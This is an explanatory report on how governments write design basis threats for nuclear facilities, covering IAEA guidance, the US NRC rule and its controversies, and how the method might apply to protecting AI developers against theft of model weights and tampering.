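# Design basis threats in nuclear security and their use for protecting AI developers

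## What a design basis threat is and what an AI developer has to protect

A design basis threat (DBT) is a government's written description of the attackers that a nuclear facility must be able to defeat. The company that runs the facility plans its fences, guards and computer defences around it. The DBT also limits the company's responsibility, because stopping stronger attackers is mainly the state's job. Researchers worried about the theft of advanced AI systems have started to study the rules for nuclear and other hazardous industries, because AI developers are also private companies holding something that a foreign intelligence service may want.

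### A definition and an example

The usual definition of a DBT comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes guidance on nuclear security. Its 2021 guide for governments, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, defines a DBT as "the attributes and characteristics of potential insider and/or external adversaries" who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a site, and "against which a physical protection system is designed and evaluated". An insider is a person with authorised access. Under this definition, the engineer who designs the defences and the inspector who evaluates them work from the same description of the adversary.

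The guide includes a model DBT, a form on which a government fills in the number of attackers, their weapons and tools, whether they are willing to die, what they know about the site and what help they have inside it. The form also has entries for malware, skill at deceiving staff and influence over suppliers, even though the definition uses the word "physical".

An invented entry might list six people with semi-automatic weapons and portable power tools who know the plant's layout because a maintenance worker has described it to them. (A worker who only supplies information is a passive insider; one who also switched off an alarm would be an active insider.) The company has to work out which route the six would take through its own plant, how long each wall and door would delay them, and how likely the sensors are to detect them. If they need eight minutes from the first alarm to reach the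 fuel store and the guards need ten, the plant fails the test, and the company can fit a heavier door or move the guard post, whichever is cheaper.

Sixty attackers with military explosives would be a beyond-design-basis threat. The IAEA assigns the main responsibility for countering such threats to the state, which should have a contingency plan for them. The company's doors and guards still give some protection, and the company may also have to help the state's forces or limit the damage.

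### Why "design basis"

The term "design basis" comes from engineering, where it means the conditions a structure is designed to withstand, such as a stated wave height for a sea wall or a stated load for a bridge. Nuclear engineers likewise speak of a design basis accident or a design basis earthquake, which the reactor has to withstand without an unacceptable release of radiation. More severe events remain possible, and people prepare for them by other means, such as warnings, evacuation and emergency crews. A sea wall is not defective just because a wave higher than the specified height goes over it, but the people it protects may question who chose that height.

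Applied to security, a design basis describes the attackers a company must be able to stop, since no company can promise to stop every conceivable one. Someone else can then check whether the company meets that standard. Setting the standard is still a political choice, and the IAEA advises governments to weigh cost and the effect on operations when they decide where the company's responsibility ends.

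Unlike waves, attackers can adapt to defenses. If they learn that the guards have prepared for six people, they can bring seven. The IAEA therefore advises governments to protect a DBT as sensitive information.

### State, regulator and operator

The state, the regulator and the operator share the work. The state gathers intelligence about possible attackers and decides which of them the operator must be able to handle (the IAEA's guide sets out the drafting steps). The regulator, a public body with legal powers over the industry, passes the DBT to operators and judges their plans. The operator is the company that runs the protected facility, such as a power plant licensee or, by analogy, an AI developer. In the United States, the regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose regulations have contained DBTs since 1979. Each licensee develops a defence for its own site, and the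 NRC reviews and approves the plans.

That arrangement is a performance-based rule, which specifies the adversary to be defeated and lets the operator choose the measures. A prescriptive rule lists the security measures to be installed. The regulator analyses the threat itself, often without sharing any threat information, and gives the operator only the resulting list. For AI, such a list might resemble *Baseline Security Controls*, voluntary guidance from the American research organisation RAND. One of its items is to monitor the entrances to computing facilities with cameras and keep the access records for 90 days. An inspector can check this quickly, but a company could keep every record as required and still have its models stolen remotely.

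Some people still prefer lists. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records and several other fields, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cyber security. A security manager who had worked under the detailed rules for classified information liked them because they left little room for doubt. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid and said companies follow them without thinking. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. Requiring a perimeter fence makes little sense on an open campus, where a good lock on the right door would protect the chemicals better. They could not determine which kind of rule produces better security, because there is little public data on how well the covered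 companies perform.

If a flexible rule requires only that a company "deter theft", the company and its auditor can disagree endlessly about how much deterrence is enough, and Mitch and colleagues note that an auditor's judgement on this is subjective. A DBT narrows the disagreement by describing the thief. The two sides can still dispute whether six people with power tools would get through the door, but they can calculate the answer and even test it.

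The IAEA acknowledges that a performance-based rule with a DBT requires more skill and staff from both the regulator and the operator. It advises states to consider this method for the most sensitive category of nuclear material and for sites where sabotage could cause a serious release of radiation. For less dangerous material, a state can use a list of required measures. Whether AI developers should be treated like reactors or like minor radioactive sources depends on what an attacker could do with what they hold.

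### What an AI developer holds

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that weights deserve special attention because they are the product of enormous computing power, large collections of data and a stock of technical improvements. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Both models are old by now, but they show how much a thief can save by stealing the weights instead of training a model. The thief still needs some computers and the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

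Someone who steals a model also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that offers its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it has no such control over someone who runs a private copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give companies a reason to be careful.

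The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, but anyone with unthrottled access could copy them trivially, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Copying one terabyte takes about 17 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second, and eleven and a half days over one physically limited to a megabyte a second. Limiting the connection's speed therefore delays a thief, roughly as a heavy door does at a nuclear fuel store, but the delay helps only if somebody notices the copying before it is finished.

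Other assets are harder to secure. A later RAND report discusses "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind progress in AI. These are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, so there is no single place to guard. An architecture is also small enough for an engineer to memorize. Developers often collect training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, who can sell it to others. Keeping such data secret may be impossible, but developers still have reason to care whether someone has altered it.

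An attacker can therefore do two kinds of harm. Exfiltration means copying protected data, here model weights, out of the owner's control. Model tampering means secretly altering a model, its training data or its code so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The two correspond loosely to theft and sabotage in the IAEA's definition. Tampering can begin well outside the developer's premises. The law firm Wiley's summary of a 2026 draft from the US standards agency NIST, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, describes attackers who poison training data or manipulate the ready-made models that developers build on.

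Existing security standards for data centres fit these assets poorly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* identifies several gaps, including the lack of a definition of critical data that covers weights, training runs and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The industry also lacks a common vocabulary for events such as the exfiltration of weights or the sabotage of a training run. A government writing a DBT for AI would first have to decide what the hypothetical attacker wants.

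How often such attacks succeed is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. The two findings are compatible if leaks are counted separately from thefts. The absence of confirmed thefts is weak reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never learn that it was copied.

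### The question, and how far anyone has taken it

Setting a design basis threat for AI developers raises the questions of whether a government could specify the attacker that a developer must defeat, and who would be responsible for stronger ones. The second question is more pressing for AI, because the attackers who cause most concern are states. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*, and conclude that AI companies face threats from nation-states that no single company can handle alone. (Several authors work for a firm that sells security testing to AI developers, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.) A national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems tops their list of important tasks, and no company could supply one. Developers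 also lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold, so a company that wrote its own threat description would have to guess at the most important part.

No known proposal applies the whole method to AI developers under the name "design basis threat", but several use parts of it. The closest legal proposal is from Mitch and colleagues, who outline four options for regulation. In one, Congress would require developers of high-risk models to submit security plans to a new institute in the US Department of Commerce. The institute would approve the plans, inspect the companies and have government teams try to break in. Its requirements would include goals for protection against nation-states, but the outline doesn't specify the attackers' numbers, tools or budget. Mitch and colleagues also note that strict requirements could favour rich companies over small ones and slow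 American developers down against foreign competitors, and that AI has little of the history of accidents that helps to justify regulation in other fields.

A less centralised approach would be to set a security standard for data centres. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends a standard that starts from current good practice and rises in phases until it is sufficient against sophisticated state attackers. Governments could then make the standard a condition of buying AI services or permitting exports.

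The most specific description of an attacker comes from a non-profit group's preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). SL5 is the highest of five security levels devised by RAND. The draft describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. They spend years on the task, have up to $1 billion, and can use a state's infrastructure and the access it has built up over decades. The draft thus specifies the attackers' number, skill, funding and persistence, which are all entries in the IAEA's form.

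However, it fills them in with the kind of attacker that a nuclear regulator would tend to leave to the state. A DBT describes an attacker below the level at which the government takes over, whereas Thiergart and colleagues start from the most capable attacker and ask what a company would need to stop it. They do not assume that a company can do this alone. Their draft calls for air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, and for staff vetting as thorough as a private employer can make it. They list as an open question whether such vetting is good enough against this attacker or whether the government would have to take part.

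## How the IAEA tells states to write a design basis threat

Before a government can fill in the IAEA's form, it has to decide which potential attackers of a nuclear site to include. Most of the 2021 guide is about that decision. The guide is not binding, but the IAEA sent the draft to all its member states for comment and describes the recommendations as an international consensus. A government first prepares a national threat assessment, which describes the attackers the country might face, and then drafts a DBT from that assessment.

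### The national threat assessment

Intelligence agencies, the police, the armed forces, several ministries and the nuclear regulator compile the assessment together. The IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009), the guide's first edition, explains that they need each other's expertise because intelligence analysts may know little about nuclear plants and regulators may never have assessed a threat. Operators contribute what they know about local threats and past incidents.

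The IAEA wants analysts to look beyond past attacks and include credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, attackers who work in stages over long periods, and tampering with equipment or software before delivery. It also suggests looking at attacks on other critical infrastructure. For each possible adversary, the analysts go through 20 attributes, including motive, funding, local sympathisers, knowledge of the site and the skill to disguise where a computer intrusion came from. They will often lack data on some of these, so they record how far they trust each piece of information. That depends on the source's technical expertise as well as its honesty, since an honest informant can still misjudge what a piece of malware does.

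The assessment describes potential attackers and what they can do, but leaves out attack scenarios. Operators later work out what those attackers could do at a particular site.

### The five drafting tasks

Suppose that a country's assessment describes four groups:

- protesters who climb fences and hang banners
- a smuggling gang of ten with automatic weapons and money for bribes, which has never shown any interest in nuclear material
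- a militant cell of five with semi-automatic weapons, power tools and a small amount of explosives, whose members are willing to die
- a hostile neighbour's special forces

The government first screens these groups. It identifies the targets where an attack could have unacceptable radiological consequences and asks which groups could cause them. Each state defines for itself what level is unacceptable. The protesters could not cause such consequences even with unrestricted access, so the government may drop them.

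The government cannot leave the militants out of the DBT on the ground that the plant's vault would stop them. The IAEA tells governments to ignore existing defences when they assess an adversary, and calls this a deliberately conservative assumption. Without it, the reasoning would be circular. If the government left the militants out because of the vault, nothing in the DBT would require a vault, and the operator could later remove it to save money.

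The smugglers have the means but no known motive. A government may exclude such a group, but the IAEA urges caution when the group is highly capable. The government should ask whether the group's apparent motives fit the harm in question and how good the evidence about those motives is. A smuggling gang could sell stolen nuclear material, but it has little reason to spread radiation over the region where it does business. The form has separate entries for theft and sabotage, so the government can list the gang under theft but not sabotage. The government should record its reasons for each exclusion and reconsider them when new information arrives.

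A lack of information about a threat can be a reason for more protection. A list of required measures is normally enough for less dangerous material, but the IAEA advises states to consider a DBT if their assessment finds a highly capable group whose intentions are unknown, or if the data are too poor to judge.

The second task is to collate the attributes of the remaining groups into types of adversary. The IAEA requires each type to have a combination of attributes that could realistically occur in one adversary. This rules out simply combining the worst attributes of every group, such as the gang's numbers, automatic weapons and bribes with the militants' explosives and readiness to die. The IAEA pointed out in 2009 that some of the worst attributes may even be incompatible. Designing a plant to stop an impossible attacker wastes money. However, neither edition defines "credible", and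 a group that looks impossible today may be one that nobody has encountered yet.

In the third task, the government adjusts the result for policy reasons. Caution tends to raise the assumed capabilities, because intelligence is uncertain and threats grow while a plant is in operation. Our government might therefore assume six militants although it knows of only five. Weighing costs and benefits can lower the assumed capabilities. The IAEA suggests considering the value of the plant to society, the harm from a successful attack and the cost of preventing it, then comparing the resulting protection with that of explosives, chemicals and biological agents that could do similar harm. The government might then decide not to assume that the militants have explosives. The remaining threat would be the one in the earlier example, six people with semi-automatic weapons and power tools.

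This is the least transparent part of the method. An engineer who reads the finished DBT can't tell whether it omits explosives because no group has them or because defending against them would cost too much. The 2009 edition warned that concern about costs should not lead a government to understate the threat. The 2021 edition does not repeat that warning. It asks governments to give written reasons for dropping an adversary, but not for lowering an adversary's capability.

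The fourth task is to tailor the description to particular sites or activities. Operators of a coastal plant may have to prepare for attackers in boats, while those moving fuel by lorry may have to prepare for an ambush. Finally, the government seeks comments from other authorities and the operators, and one designated authority decides on the text and takes responsibility for it. If a plant is still being designed, the state may choose to plan for stronger attackers than the current assessment describes, because adding a thicker wall later costs more.

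### The threshold between operator and state

The special forces stay on the list after screening because they have the capability and, in a war, might have the motive. But they exceed the threshold above which the state has the main responsibility, so the DBT does not include them. The IAEA's reason for this threshold is that an operator may lack the means to stop such attackers.

The guide advises states to weigh cost and operations when setting the threshold, but gives no number or formula for it. The IAEA also offers no test for separating what an operator cannot do from what it would prefer not to pay for. Considering cost fits poorly with the rule about existing defences, because a state may make the DBT less demanding if an operator has limited resources but not if it has a strong vault.

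The IAEA's 2009 guidance also limited which attackers the state itself had to plan for. It divided attackers into three bands. The operator had the main responsibility for those up to the DBT, and the state had it for those from there up to a "maximum" threat. Nobody would set aside resources against anything stronger. The 2021 edition has no such upper limit. The older scheme was more transparent, since it made a government decide which attackers it would not plan for at all.

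### The model table

The form is a table in the guide's appendix, with one column for armed adversaries and one for unarmed ones. In the first rows, a government states whether the adversaries intend theft or sabotage. For theft, it can add how much material they would take, and whether all at once or in small amounts over time. The next five rows apply to every kind of attack and include funding (low or high) and the use of stealth or force. Eight rows cover physical attacks, including explosives and willingness to kill.

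The remaining six rows describe the attackers' computer skills and resources:

| Cyber row | What the government can enter |
|---|---|
| Software tools | Standard tools, malware or tools the attackers developed themselves |
| Expertise | Deceiving staff, using commercial tools, writing new ones, or knowledge of office systems, process control or the site's own IT |
| Hardware tools | Computers, mobile phones, or a connection to cables or routers |
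| Influence on the supply chain | Yes or no |
| Persistence | Long-term or repeated attacks |
| Contributing insider | Someone with access rights, or with control of plant systems as an ordinary user, administrator or outside vendor |

The 2009 edition covered computer skills in one line of a list of attributes. The new rows are a clear improvement, and a government filling in the table for an AI developer would rely mostly on them. But they are less exact than the physical rows. An engineer can design a wall to withstand a stated quantity of explosive, whereas "yes" under supply chain influence could mean one bribed technician at a small supplier or secret changes to the chips in every server, which require very different defences.

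### From a description to an attack

Each operator works with the regulator to turn the DBT into attack scenarios for its own site, including routes, delays and chances of detection like those in the earlier example. The IAEA wants these scenarios to cover all credible combinations of the attributes in the DBT, including insiders who work with outsiders. Planners should also consider whether different adversaries might cooperate. For example, the smugglers could get a floor plan from a bribed employee and sell it to the militants, even though the DBT lists the two groups as separate types.

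The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, published in 2025, recommends scenarios that are as challenging for a site as practicable but stay within the DBT. If the DBT specifies six attackers, for example, an evaluator who tests against seven may learn something useful but can no longer tell whether the operator has met its obligation.

In these scenarios, computer attacks mostly support physical ones. The IAEA considers a cyber-attack alone very unlikely to be enough to remove nuclear material, which someone still has to carry out of the building. But it could silence an alarm or falsify an access card before armed intruders arrive. This combination is called a blended attack. The IAEA's assumption would not hold for model weights, which a thief can copy remotely.

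### Detection, delay and response

The earlier example compared the attackers' eight minutes with the guards' ten. The calculation in the IAEA's handbook on designing physical protection also accounts for the chance that nobody detects the attackers in time.

Detection begins when a sensor reacts and ends when a person confirms that the alarm is genuine. If a fence sensor reacts to 80% of intruders and the staff correctly assess 75% of those alarms, the probability of detection at the fence is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Delay is the time that barriers add to the attackers' task. In the response, enough guards arrive in the right place to interrupt the attackers and then try to defeat them. The protection works if, after a sensor picks up the attackers, they need more time to finish their task than the guards need to respond.

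Delay before the attackers are detected doesn't help, because no guards are on the way yet. If the first sensor is on the fence, a ditch outside the fence that slows the attackers by four minutes gives the guards no extra time to respond.

Take an invented plant where the guards need six minutes from the moment a sensor reacts. The attackers have to pass three sensors:

| Sensor | Probability of detection | Time the attackers still need | In time for the guards? |
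|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 60% | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Building door | 50% | 7 minutes | Yes |
| Vault door | 90% | 3 minutes | No |

The building door is the "critical detection point", the last place where detection leaves the guards enough time to interrupt the attack. The best sensor is on the vault door, but it doesn't raise the probability of interruption, because attackers first detected there would finish three minutes before the guards arrived. The guards therefore interrupt the attack only if at least one of the first two sensors leads to detection. The probability that both fail is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, so the probability of interruption is 80%.

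Guards who arrive in time can still lose the fight. If they win nine times out of ten, the overall effectiveness is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

Suppose the operator fits a heavier vault door that takes four minutes longer to cut through. The attackers need seven more minutes after they reach it, so the third sensor now counts as well. With the old door, even a better sensor there would have made no difference. The probability that all three sensors fail is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2%, so the probability of interruption rises to 98%. Overall effectiveness rises to about 88%, without new sensors or additional guards.

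The calculation also shows how much a single entry in the DBT can matter. If the government put explosives back in the DBT, and those explosives reduced the new door's delay to that of the old one, effectiveness would fall back to 72%. The operator would then have to make up the lost time another way, perhaps by stationing the guards closer.

Attackers can choose their route, so the operator has to repeat the calculation for every credible one. The handbook's example has two ways through the outer boundary and four ways into the building, which makes eight routes. If the probability of interruption is too low on any of them, the whole design is inadequate.

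These percentages are less exact than they look. The figure for the guards' success may come from expert judgement, simulations or a small number of expensive exercises. Multiplying the sensors' failure rates also assumes that the sensors fail independently, but a single computer attack could defeat all three at once by feeding false alarm data or camera pictures to the control room. This is why the IAEA wants evaluators to examine blended attacks as well.

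### Reviews and sudden threats

A DBT goes out of date as attackers change. The IAEA suggests reviewing it periodically, for example every 12 to 18 months, whereas the 2009 edition of its guidance left the interval entirely to each state. A state should review the DBT sooner if an attack anywhere, even outside the nuclear industry, changes the perceived threat, if the law changes who is responsible for what, or if a site starts using nuclear material in a new way. An operator can also propose a review.

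A review does not have to lead to a new DBT. The IAEA calls for a revision when the underlying assessment has changed substantially and fundamentally. This gives operators some stability, which they need because a new DBT may require new walls and more guards.

If intelligence received between reviews suggests that attackers have acquired an unexpected capability, the authorities should quickly tell the affected operators and deal with the threat separately until they can revise the DBT. An operator that hears of such a threat informally should tell the regulator. The IAEA also recommends agreeing in advance on a series of raised threat levels, each with its own extra security measures, so that operators already know what to do when the regulator announces a higher level.

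## The US rule for nuclear plants and the limit of the operator's duty

The American DBT has been in force since 1979, thirty years before the first edition of the IAEA's guide. The NRC sets it out in federal regulations (10 CFR 73.1), which describe one threat for sabotage and one for theft. Nuclear power plants have to defend against sabotage, and factories that handle large amounts of weapons-usable uranium or plutonium have to defend against both.

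### How the rule became stricter

Before September 2001, the rule described the saboteurs as "several persons" with military training, automatic weapons and explosives they could carry. They might have one employee's help and a four-wheel-drive vehicle to use as transport or as a bomb.

After the September 11 attacks, the NRC reviewed this description with intelligence and law enforcement agencies and asked the industry and the states for comments. On April 29, 2003, it ordered the plants to prepare for stronger attackers. Operators had to add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the buildings and screen their employees more thoroughly.

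The orders applied only to existing licensees, so the NRC had to amend the regulation to cover future plants. Congress required the amendment in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which listed 12 factors for the agency to consider. The NRC interpreted the act as requiring it to consider each factor but not necessarily to include it in the rule. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) contains the final rule and replies to 919 public comments.

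The NRC included most of the items that concern an attacker's methods and resources: coordinated teams, suicide attacks, help from several employees, detailed knowledge of the plant, attacks by water, and larger bombs and modern weapons. It added an explicit mention of computer attacks only in the final version, after a commenter asked for one. It left out long-lasting fires because a fire is a result of an attack, not a characteristic of the attacker. It dealt with attacks on shipments of spent fuel and with emergency planning separately. The theft of nuclear material already had its own DBT, and the September 11 attacks had prompted the review itself. The remaining item, attacks from the air, caused most of the controversy.

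### The attacker in the public text

Under the version that took effect in April 2007, a power plant has to defend against attackers with these attributes:

- They can attack as one group, as several groups or as separate individuals, through one or more entry points.
- They have military training, are willing to kill or be killed, and know enough about the plant to find the equipment that matters.
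- They may have active or passive help from insiders.
- They carry automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy.
- They carry explosives and incapacitating agents.
- They can use land and water vehicles to get close to vital areas.
- They may combine the assault with a vehicle bomb, delivered by land or water.

The rule also lists an internal threat and a cyber-attack, without describing either in any detail.

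The published rule omits the number of attackers, which the NRC keeps in secret annexes along with the exact weapons and the size of the bombs. But the NRC has explained how it arrived at the number. Its analysts compared the sizes of the groups in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the few very large ones. They also studied the rare attacks on guarded sites and terrorists' own training manuals.

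Even counting the attackers in a known case can require judgement. Several commenters wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number who took part in the September 11 attacks. The NRC replied that the US government's terrorism report for 2001 described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted one act by four teams. The same event can therefore count in the statistics as one group of 19 or four groups of four or five.

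Small changes in wording also affected what the NRC could require. The old rule described weapons "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons. The new rule uses only "including", so the agency can add heavier weapons in the annexes without amending the regulation. The draft described attackers as operating in "one or more teams", and critics argued that an operator could choose to prepare for just one team. The final text requires the operator to prepare for each mode of attack it lists.

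### Enemies of the United States

An older regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, excuses operators from taking measures specifically against attacks or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted it in 1967, when people were worried that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. The regulation is still in force, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* quotes its text.

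The words "other person" are a problem because they could include terrorists. Commenters on the 2007 rule asked why the NRC did not count a group like al-Qaeda as an enemy of the state. The NRC replied that the DBT describes what attackers can do, regardless of their nationality or sponsor. It explained that the main purpose of 50.13 was to relieve private companies of having to defend against attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out.

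Suppose two groups with the same rifles and explosives approach a plant, one made up of domestic extremists and the other sent by a foreign government. The guards can't tell them apart, and the same fences and alarms work against both. The exemption matters when the foreign government can do something the extremists can't, such as fire a cruise missile. The operator doesn't have to build defences against that kind of attack.

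The NRC also distinguishes an "enemy of the state" from a beyond-design-basis threat. A very large terrorist group could exceed the DBT without being an enemy of the state under 50.13. The agency can therefore strengthen the DBT without automatically conflicting with that older regulation. In practice, however, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to relax many of the security rules, still describes the DBT as focused on non-state attackers.

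This distinction would be harder to apply to AI developers. A cruise missile almost certainly comes from a state, but a foreign intelligence service can enter a network with the same stolen password a criminal would use. If a government copied 50.13 for AI, it would excuse developers from taking special measures against the attackers who cause the most concern.

### What private guards can be expected to do

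The NRC decides how strong a terrorist group the DBT should include by asking what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to stop, since the exemption for enemies of the state does not settle this. The Congressional Research Service reports that when the NRC announced the 2003 orders, it called the new DBT the largest reasonable threat that a regulated private force should have to defend against "under existing law". The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005), the draft of the later rule, combined this test with evidence from past attacks and intelligence about domestic threats.

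Nuclear guards are civilians and by law can generally carry only weapons available to civilians, so the NRC considers it unreasonable to demand a defence that would require military weapons. This limit can change, because the 2005 act allowed the NRC to authorise more powerful weapons for guards, and the agency accepted that better means of defence could justify a stronger DBT.

Some commenters suspected that the NRC had based the DBT on what operators could afford. That would have been illegal, because a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what level of protection is adequate. The agency denied the charge, but said it might consider cost when it worked out the details of how operators should comply. Those details are in the same secret documents that specify the attackers' exact weapons, so outsiders can't check whether concern about cost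 led the NRC to define a weaker threat. The IAEA's guidance, by contrast, explicitly includes cost among the factors states should weigh.

Other commenters wanted a clear boundary between the operator's responsibilities and the government's. The NRC replied that a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable. It expects guards to resist attackers who exceed the DBT, though less effectively, while police and federal forces come to help. This is sensible during an attack, when nobody should be arguing over who is responsible for which attackers. It is less satisfactory for planning, because the rule tells operators which attackers to prepare for but does not oblige any government agency to prepare for attackers who exceed the DBT. The NRC cannot order the military to protect a plant.

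One proposed solution was to replace the private guards with federal ones. The NRC estimated that this would require more than 7,000 new federal employees, over twice its own staff, and might well cost more than $1 billion a year. It also expected confusion if the company ran the reactor while the government commanded the guards. The agency had already told Congress in 1976 that federal guards would be no more effective than properly trained private ones. Soldiers and police outside the plant cause fewer command problems, and the National Guard has provided such protection at a number of sites.

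### Aircraft

In July 2004, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, petitioned the NRC to base the DBT on what the September 11 attackers had been able to do, with a margin of safety. The group also wanted operators to surround their reactors with shields of steel beams and cables that could stop a jumbo jet. Supporters called the idea "beamhenge". About 820 comments on the draft rule favoured this barrier or a similar one.

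The threat was plausible. In a taped interview broadcast in September 2002, al-Qaeda was said to have initially included a nuclear plant among its targets for the 2001 attacks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the designers of existing plants had not analysed deliberate crashes by large airliners full of fuel. The industry answered that nuclear plants are small, low targets and that an aircraft would probably not reach the reactor vessel even if it broke through the containment building.

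The NRC refused to put aircraft in the DBT. Shooting one down would take missiles, which belong to the military. Somebody would have to identify the aircraft as hostile and get permission to fire within a very short time, and the wreckage might fall on people nearby. The agency thought airport security, reinforced cockpit doors and the air force were better ways to prevent an attack.

These objections do not apply to a steel barrier, which requires no missiles and no decision to fire. The NRC rejected barriers because it judged that operators could already limit the damage sufficiently. In February 2002, it had ordered them to plan how to keep the reactor and spent fuel cool after losing a large part of the plant to fire or explosion. It then had engineers study what an aircraft crash would do at a limited number of plants, and they found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the reactor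 core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

The case against barriers therefore depends heavily on studies that outsiders could not examine in full, because the NRC published only a summary. Inspections in 2002 and 2003 also found significant differences between plants' emergency plans. The NRC then issued more guidance and inspected every plant again in 2005.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other opponents then challenged the rule in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, mainly because it left out attacks from the air. The court upheld the rule in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). Judges who review a federal regulation ask whether the agency considered what the law required and explained its decision reasonably. The court therefore found that the NRC could lawfully leave aircraft out of the DBT, without deciding whether the plants would survive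 a crash.

For new reactors, the NRC addressed aircraft crashes through building design. In June 2009, it began requiring designers to show that if a large airliner hit the plant, the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact, and the spent fuel would remain safe. Westinghouse had already proposed adding steel plates to the concrete shield building of its AP1000 reactor. The requirement adds no duties for guards and does not change the DBT.

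According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*, the NRC has proposed to let the aircraft requirement expire on January 8, 2027, along with other regulations it considers unnecessary for its legal duties.

### Is the threat strong enough?

In March 2006, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how the NRC had developed the 2003 DBT. The NRC's threat analysts had sent a draft to the nuclear industry for comment, and later weakened some of the attacker capabilities that the industry had objected to. GAO did not conclude that the objections had caused the changes, but it found that the process created an appearance of industry influence. It recommended that the analysts who assess the threat not also collect the industry's comments, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what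 a private guard force can reasonably be expected to stop.

The 2007 rule contained no such criteria. The NRC argued that detailed criteria would unduly restrict its judgement, which rested on 30 years of experience. It had also shown drafts of the rule's secret annexes to the industry's trade association, because operators needed the information to plan their defences. The NRC said it neither received nor considered any private comments on the rule in return.

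Operators have useful knowledge, but the stage at which they comment matters. Under the IAEA's method, if the industry persuades the government to omit a weapon from the DBT, the weapon remains in the national threat assessment, and officials can see that someone other than the operator has to deal with it. If the industry's objections change the assessment itself, the weapon may disappear from both documents.

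In January 2009, the NRC's staff proposed adding to the attackers' capabilities in the DBT's secret annexes, but the proposal failed when the commissioners split two to two, with one seat vacant. The Congressional Research Service, which relied on news reports for this vote, also describes critics' complaints that the DBT omitted common terrorist weapons such as rocket-propelled grenades. The public cannot properly judge these complaints without seeing the annexes, but the tied vote shows that informed people disagreed about how strong the DBT should be.

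A more fundamental criticism is that sites holding identical or equivalent nuclear material could have different levels of protection because different agencies were responsible for them. Kirkham and Kuperman (2013) made this criticism in *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, which compared the DBTs of the NRC, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense. The University of Texas project had funding from the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

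Kirkham and Kuperman proposed a single DBT for all sites where an attack could be catastrophic, including power reactors and places that hold nuclear weapons or significant amounts of weapons-usable material. If a private operator could not meet it for economic or legal reasons, the government would supply the missing protection. They criticised the existing practice of assuming a weaker attacker when the operator could not stop a stronger one, even though a company's budget has no effect on terrorists' capabilities.

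The proposal is most convincing for sites that hold the same material, and less convincing when comparing reactors with nuclear weapons. Kirkham and Kuperman acknowledge that the damage from a sabotaged reactor would be concentrated in one region, whereas terrorists could detonate a stolen weapon anywhere. They answer that the government lacks reliable information about the relative consequences of attacks and about which sites terrorists would prefer, so it cannot justify protecting sites against different threats. But the difference could still be large even if its exact size is uncertain.

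The NRC had already taken a narrower view in 2007, when it agreed that comparable sites should have the same DBT but exempted research reactors, including some with highly enriched uranium, because it considered the risk relatively low. It had also relaxed some of the theft requirements for plutonium fuel at the Catawba power plant. Each fuel assembly was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, and a thief would have needed an elaborate process to extract the plutonium. The agency was judging how useful the material would be to a thief as well as what it contained.

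### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the NRC to revise its regulations, reduce unnecessary burdens and make the security rules "responsive to credible risks". The agency proposed new security rules in June 2026. They were probably still a proposal in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a licensing rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

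The NRC would keep the DBT in 10 CFR 73.1 as the standard for power plants but change how operators can meet it. Operators would have to provide "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of "high assurance". The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases meant practically the same thing, and that security rules should not aim for zero risk.

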